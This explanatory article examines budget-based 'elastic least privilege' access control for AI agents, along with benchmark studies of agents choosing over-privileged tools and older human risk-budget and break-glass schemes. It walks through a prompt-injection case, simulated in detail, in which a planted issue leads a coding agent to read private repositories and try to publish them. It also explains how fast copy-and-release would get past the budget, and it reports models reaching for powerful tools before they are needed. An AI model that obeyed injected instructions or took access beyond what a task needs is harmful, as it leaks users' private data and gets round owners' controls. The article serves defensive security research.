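*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes limiting the access an agent accumulates over many requests by charging it to a limited budget. The agent starts with little access and leases more when a task needs it, and each minute of leased access uses up part of the budget. The October paper presents a mathematical model and a simulation with illustrative numbers, but no test on a real agent.

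Their example is a coding assistant connected to GitHub, where developers keep code in repositories. To summarise the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs two read-only tools. If the user has connected it using a classic personal access token with the broad "repo" scope, it can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can change things, in every repository the user can reach. In 2025, the security company Invariant Labs reported that an instruction planted in a public repository could make such an agent read the user's private repositories and publish what it found. A token that could only read that one repository would have prevented the attack, but it would be too narrow if the user next asked the assistant to fix a failing build.

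### Baseline, envelope and forbidden combinations

A program called the issuer gives the agent its credentials. The agent always holds a baseline, a small set of permissions that are not charged to the budget. The agent's owner sets an envelope, which limits what the agent can add without a policy change. In the simulation, the baseline covers reading issues in two public repositories. The envelope covers reading and writing code in those two and in the user's 48 private repositories, as well as opening pull requests.

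Any access beyond the baseline comes as a lease, which the issuer ends after a set time. The maximum is 60 minutes for reading a repository and 20 minutes for writing to it. The agent can return a lease early.

The organisation's security staff set a ceiling that rules out some actions, such as deleting a repository, and some combinations. The main forbidden combination is untrusted input, sensitive data, and a channel for sending data out or changing something. Noyan's prohibition layer targets much the same combination but applies before work starts. Parkinson and colleagues apply the ban during the task, to the access that the agent has held.

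A property stays with the session after the access that introduced it ends. When a lease on a private repository expires, the code the agent read is still in its context, and the agent could post it anywhere it can write. The issuer therefore keeps a record of the properties of everything the agent has held until the application discards that context. The agent can't clear the record by asking for a new session, and any helper agents inherit it. Marking the whole session is easier to enforce than labeling each piece of data separately, as FIDES does, but it blocks more legitimate work.

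### The price of a build fix

The agent pays a price per minute, ρ, for everything it holds beyond the baseline:

ρ = s × Σ h_g w_g.

The sum runs over the agent's current leases, g. The power of a lease, w_g, is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The multiplier s rises as the session gets closer to a forbidden combination. If φ is the largest share of any forbidden combination that the session already has, then

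s = 1 / (1 − φ).

The value of s is 1.5 with one of the three properties and 3 with two. The agent can't add the third, however much budget it has left, because the issuer checks the ban before it calculates the charge.

The factor h_g makes repeated requests use more of the budget. It starts at 1, and each earlier request, even if refused, adds at most 0.25. That added amount halves every 30 minutes.

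Suppose the user asks the agent at minute 40 to fix a failing build in one of the public repositories. The session already has untrusted input, because anyone can write a public issue, so reading the code uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units of the budget a minute. Writing to a public repository adds an outside channel, which raises s from 1.5 to 3. This doubles the charge for reading to 3 units a minute, and reading and writing together use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute.

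In the simulation, the agent first reads the code to diagnose the failure. It requests write access at minute 46 and returns both permissions at minute 52, once it has pushed the fix.

| Minutes | Access held | Price per minute | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 46 | Read | 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 | 9 |
| 46 to 52 | Read and write | 3 × (1 + 1.22 × 3) ≈ 14 | 84 |
| Total | | | 93 |

The 1.22 is the surcharge for a second request six minutes after the first. Requesting both permissions at the outset and keeping them for 20 minutes would use 12 × 20 = 240 units and leave write access open more than three times as long. Most of the saving comes from returning access early, though. An agent that took both at minute 40 and returned them at minute 52 would use 12 × 12 = 144 units.

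A user whose builds fail every day would incur this charge each time. The system suggests adding a permission to the baseline if the agent has leased it in enough of its recent tasks, and suggests removing baseline permissions that go unused. The owner decides in both cases, because frequent need doesn't show that permanent access is safe.

### An injected agent asks for private code

The simulated budget holds at most 600 units and refills at 5 units a minute. The issuer grants a request only if the budget could cover the resulting charges for ten minutes, and withdraws all leased access when the budget reaches zero.

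At minute 90, the agent starts a new session to summarise issues in a public repository. One issue contains an instruction to collect the user's private code and publish it. From minute 92, the agent asks to read a different private repository every minute. The envelope covers these repositories and the budget is full, so the issuer grants the requests. The session now contains both sensitive data and untrusted input, which raises s to 3. The surcharge for repeated requests also grows, and by the time the agent has access to eight repositories, it is using 49.3 units of its budget a minute.

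At minute 96, the agent tries to open a pull request on the public repository, which would let it publish the private code. The issuer refuses because this would complete the forbidden combination. At minute 100, access to a ninth repository would raise the charge to about 59 units a minute, and the roughly 450 units left can't cover that for ten minutes. The issuer refers the request to the owner and adds the next 21 repositories to it. The owner sees a single request for 22 private repositories during an issue summary, which should look suspicious.

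The budget runs out just after minute 110, and the issuer withdraws access to all eight repositories. At minute 125, the agent tries to open another pull request. It can no longer read any private code, but the session still carries the sensitive-data property, so the issuer refuses again.

The ban on this combination stops the agent from publishing the code. The budget only limits the agent to eight private repositories for 11 to 18 minutes each. Without the ban, the agent could have published the code from its first few repositories at minute 96, when the budget was still nearly full.

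### Bounded exposure is not bounded harm

The budget does provide a guarantee that holds whatever the model does. Let e_t be the total power of the agent's leases at time t, b the budget at the start of a period, r the refill rate and Δ any extra credit that the owner grants. Then over a period from t₀ to t₁,

∫ e_t dt ≤ b + r(t₁ − t₀) + Δ.

The agent can't spend more than it starts with plus what it receives, and the price of a lease is never lower than its power. For one hour from a full budget with no extra credit, the limit is

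600 + 5 × 60 = 900 power-minutes.

The budget would cover reading 15 repositories, or writing to five, for an hour. In a session with untrusted input and sensitive data, the charge is at least three times the power, so the budget would cover at most five private repositories for the hour. Any delay in revoking a credential would allow access beyond these limits.

The bound limits how long the agent holds access, not how much it reads, and an agent can disclose a secret in seconds. The simulated attacker used up its budget by keeping access to repositories longer than it needed to copy them. Under the same settings, an agent that copied each repository in five seconds and then returned the lease could copy all 48 in four minutes, using fewer than 100 units. The ban would still stop it from publishing the code through any channel the issuer controls. But the budget would hardly slow it down,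 so the proposal only partly solves the problem of an agent that reads 50 logs one after another.

Parkinson and colleagues accept that the bound limits exposure but not harm. They recommend either forbidding access whose misuse could not be undone or requiring approval each time it is used.

### Why the planner sees the prices

The ban and the bound would hold even if the agent knew nothing about prices. The prices are meant to help the planning model choose plans that need less access, as Zhou and Zhang also recommend. Before it picks a tool, the planner sees how much the tool would add to the current price. It also sees how much it is being charged for unused leases and why the issuer has refused a request. In the build-fix example, the budget could cover either plan, so only a planner that tries to save units would choose the one that uses fewer.

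There is good evidence that models often choose more access than they need. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolPrivBench, a benchmark with 544 scenarios. Each scenario gives an agent a task and six simulated tools. Any of the tools can complete the task, but three have more power than it requires. In one scenario, the agent has to change an employee's manager. It can use the ordinary personnel system or write directly to the employee database, which bypasses the usual checks. Two AI models and then human reviewers confirmed that the ordinary tools were sufficient.

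The ordinary tools return temporary errors, such as a service down for maintenance, and the agent has five turns. Yang and colleagues count a choice as over-privileged if the agent uses a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones. Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and under 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5.

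Errors seem to cause much of the problem. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in only five scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. General safety training didn't reliably help. It cut one Qwen model's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at tool choice reduced Qwen3-8B's rate of over-privileged choices to 27.0%.

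*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) used the same scenarios to test whether visible costs would help. The researchers labelled each tool as read, write or administer, gave it a cost from 1 to 10, and ran eight models. Visible costs helped Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, but the benefit was limited.

| Information given to the model | Used a powerful tool too early | Used a powerful tool at any point | Finished without a powerful tool |
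|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Costs | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction to use least privilege | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Costs and instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

With costs alone, the model usually tried each ordinary tool once and then used a powerful one, although retrying any ordinary tool would have worked. Three other models behaved similarly. Adding the instruction, which also advised the model to retry at the same privilege level, led it to finish many more tasks without a powerful tool.

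Labels giving response times in the same format did not reduce over-privileged choices, so the content of the labels mattered. In a smaller test on two models, most of the benefit remained when 30% of the costs were random. These results suggest that the method can tolerate some honest labeling mistakes, but also that an attacker who could change the labels could steer the agent.

This experiment tests only part of the proposal. Each tool had a fixed charge, nothing enforced a budget, and the agent had no leases to return. It is still unknown whether a planner would release access early, and early release accounts for most of the saving in the build-fix example.

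### Earlier budgets for people

Proposals to set a risk budget for access are older than AI agents. In 2004, JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the US government, reviewed how the country protects classified information. According to Secrecy News' *JASON PANEL CALLS FOR "RADICAL CHANGE" OF CLASSIFICATION SYSTEM* (2004), the panel wanted the government to decide how many secrets it could tolerate losing each year, then increase sharing until it reached that level of risk. Trying only to minimise risk would eventually stop all operations.

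JASON would have required tokens for each access according to its risk. One token might represent an average person with Secret clearance viewing one document on screen for a day. A paper copy would require more tokens because the panel considered it riskier than a single viewing on a secure terminal, The Washington Times (2004) reported.

The JASON report didn't explain how to calculate these prices. In *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security*, Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues (2007) proposed multiplying the probability of damage by its value. Their system allows requests below a lower risk boundary and refuses those above an upper one. It can grant requests between the two and charge the risk above the lower boundary to the user's personal credit. With a lower boundary of 20, a request with a risk of 35 would use 15 units of credit. Managers would later compare what each user had achieved with the risk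 charged to them. Cheng and colleagues also suggested a market in which employees could trade units of risk.

Hospitals show why employees might need such exceptions. *Budget-aware Role Based Access Control* (Salim, Reid and colleagues, 2013) cites a study of eight Norwegian hospitals where staff could override a refusal to open a patient's record. There were too many overrides to realistically review. They accounted for 17% of all accesses, and staff used them to open 54% of active records in a single month.

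Elastic least privilege deducts every access from a staff member's budget, which expires at the end of each period, and access outside the person's role uses more of it. In one example, an intern has 200 units for the week. A task outside the intern's role would normally use 7 units, but a multiplier of five raises this to 35. The intern can do it in an emergency, but the budget is too small to do it often. The multiplier is infinite if the access would break a rule that two duties must stay with different people, so this design also prohibits some combinations of duties regardless of budget.

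Salim and colleagues charge for each use, which limits how many records one person can copy, while elastic least privilege charges for the time an agent holds access. Charging for time prevents an agent from reducing the charge for a dangerous set of permissions by making many small requests, but it lets the agent read a lot quickly while using little of its budget. Adding a charge for each repository opened to the charge per minute would probably solve much of this problem.

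Employees were expected to save their budget partly because running out would attract an audit. An agent has no reason to fear an audit, so the issuer has to enforce the budget. A serious objection to these schemes was that constant budgeting would burden people, but an agent can compare at every step how much of its budget each option would use, without getting tired.

### Allowing access first and reviewing it later

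The Norwegian override is a form of "break-glass" access, in which a person bypasses a refusal in an emergency and somebody may review the decision afterwards. *Rumpole* presents a model for break-glass rules and points out that nobody in health care can anticipate every access request that should be allowed.

Povey (1999), in *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix*, extended this approach to ordinary computing and called it optimistic access control. Suppose an employee needs to print a proposal, but the printer's settings are broken and no administrator is available. An optimistic system lets the employee change the settings, logs the change and keeps enough information to reverse it. It blocks only actions that the administrator has explicitly classed as dangerous.

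Povey considers this acceptable when users are generally trustworthy, exceptions are rare and an administrator can repair any damage. It may suit health care, where delay can be harmful, but not financial systems, where the risk of fraud outweighs the convenience. Even in health care, some damage can't be repaired. An administrator can restore a patient's altered record but can't undo the loss of privacy after a curious employee reads it.

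Agents often don't meet these conditions. They frequently need unforeseen access, and a hijacked agent isn't trustworthy. Optimistic access still makes sense for changes that are easy to undo, which is why Claude Code's auto mode lets agents edit project files without review. The debugging agent could reasonably edit code this way, but it shouldn't get customer records just because someone will check later.

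### Drained budgets, blocked work and unknown credentials

Critics can fairly call the prices arbitrary, since nothing makes writing exactly three times as dangerous as reading. Parkinson and colleagues reply that the guarantees hold for any positive weights, and that the order of the prices matters more than their exact values. But the weights and the budget determine how much access the bound allows, and they are hard to choose. *Optimal budget allocation in budget-based access control* observes that earlier research focused on how to use budgets and neglected how large they should be. Parkinson and colleagues suggest replaying recorded tasks to find settings that rarely interrupt legitimate work but exhaust an attacker's budget early.

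The charge for access also depends little on what the data contains. If the orders log and the payroll log both count as sensitive, reading either uses the same amount of the budget, so the owner has to leave payroll out of the envelope. Showing the charges creates another risk, because an agent compromised by prompt injection can use the higher ones to identify which repositories hold sensitive data.

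An attacker can also drain the budget to stop legitimate work. A session's helper agents share its budget, which is tied to the owner's credentials, so starting another agent doesn't create a new budget. After the simulated attack, the budget would take two hours to refill completely. Because repeated requests carry a surcharge, a user who wanted another build fix would have to wait about an hour before the agent could get read and write access together, unless the owner granted extra credit. The delay is inconvenient but doesn't leak data, and an empty budget during an issue summary is a useful warning.

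The ban on combinations causes more difficulty in ordinary work. A developer may want to move private code into a public repository, but an agent that has read public issues and private code can't write there. A new session doesn't help if the task brings back the same properties. The debugging agent could have the same problem because the production log contains both customer data and text from outsiders. If pushing a fix counts as changing something outside the agent, the issuer would refuse permission to push it. The owner would then have to approve an exception, or a trusted process would have to pass cleaned-up information to a separate session.

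These protections also depend on correct labels. If somebody registers a tool without noting that it can send data out, the agent can complete the forbidden combination undetected. Parkinson and colleagues suggest having a model propose the labels and a program check them against the tool's permissions and code.

The hardest requirement is that the agent must be able to act only through the issuer. A tool may hold its own password, or a server may keep an old token. For example, if the user's classic token stays on the tool server, the issuer may record that the agent can read issues in two repositories while the token still gives it access to all 50. GitHub can already issue tokens for named repositories that expire after an hour, but a six-minute lease would require revoking the token early or putting a program between the agent and GitHub.
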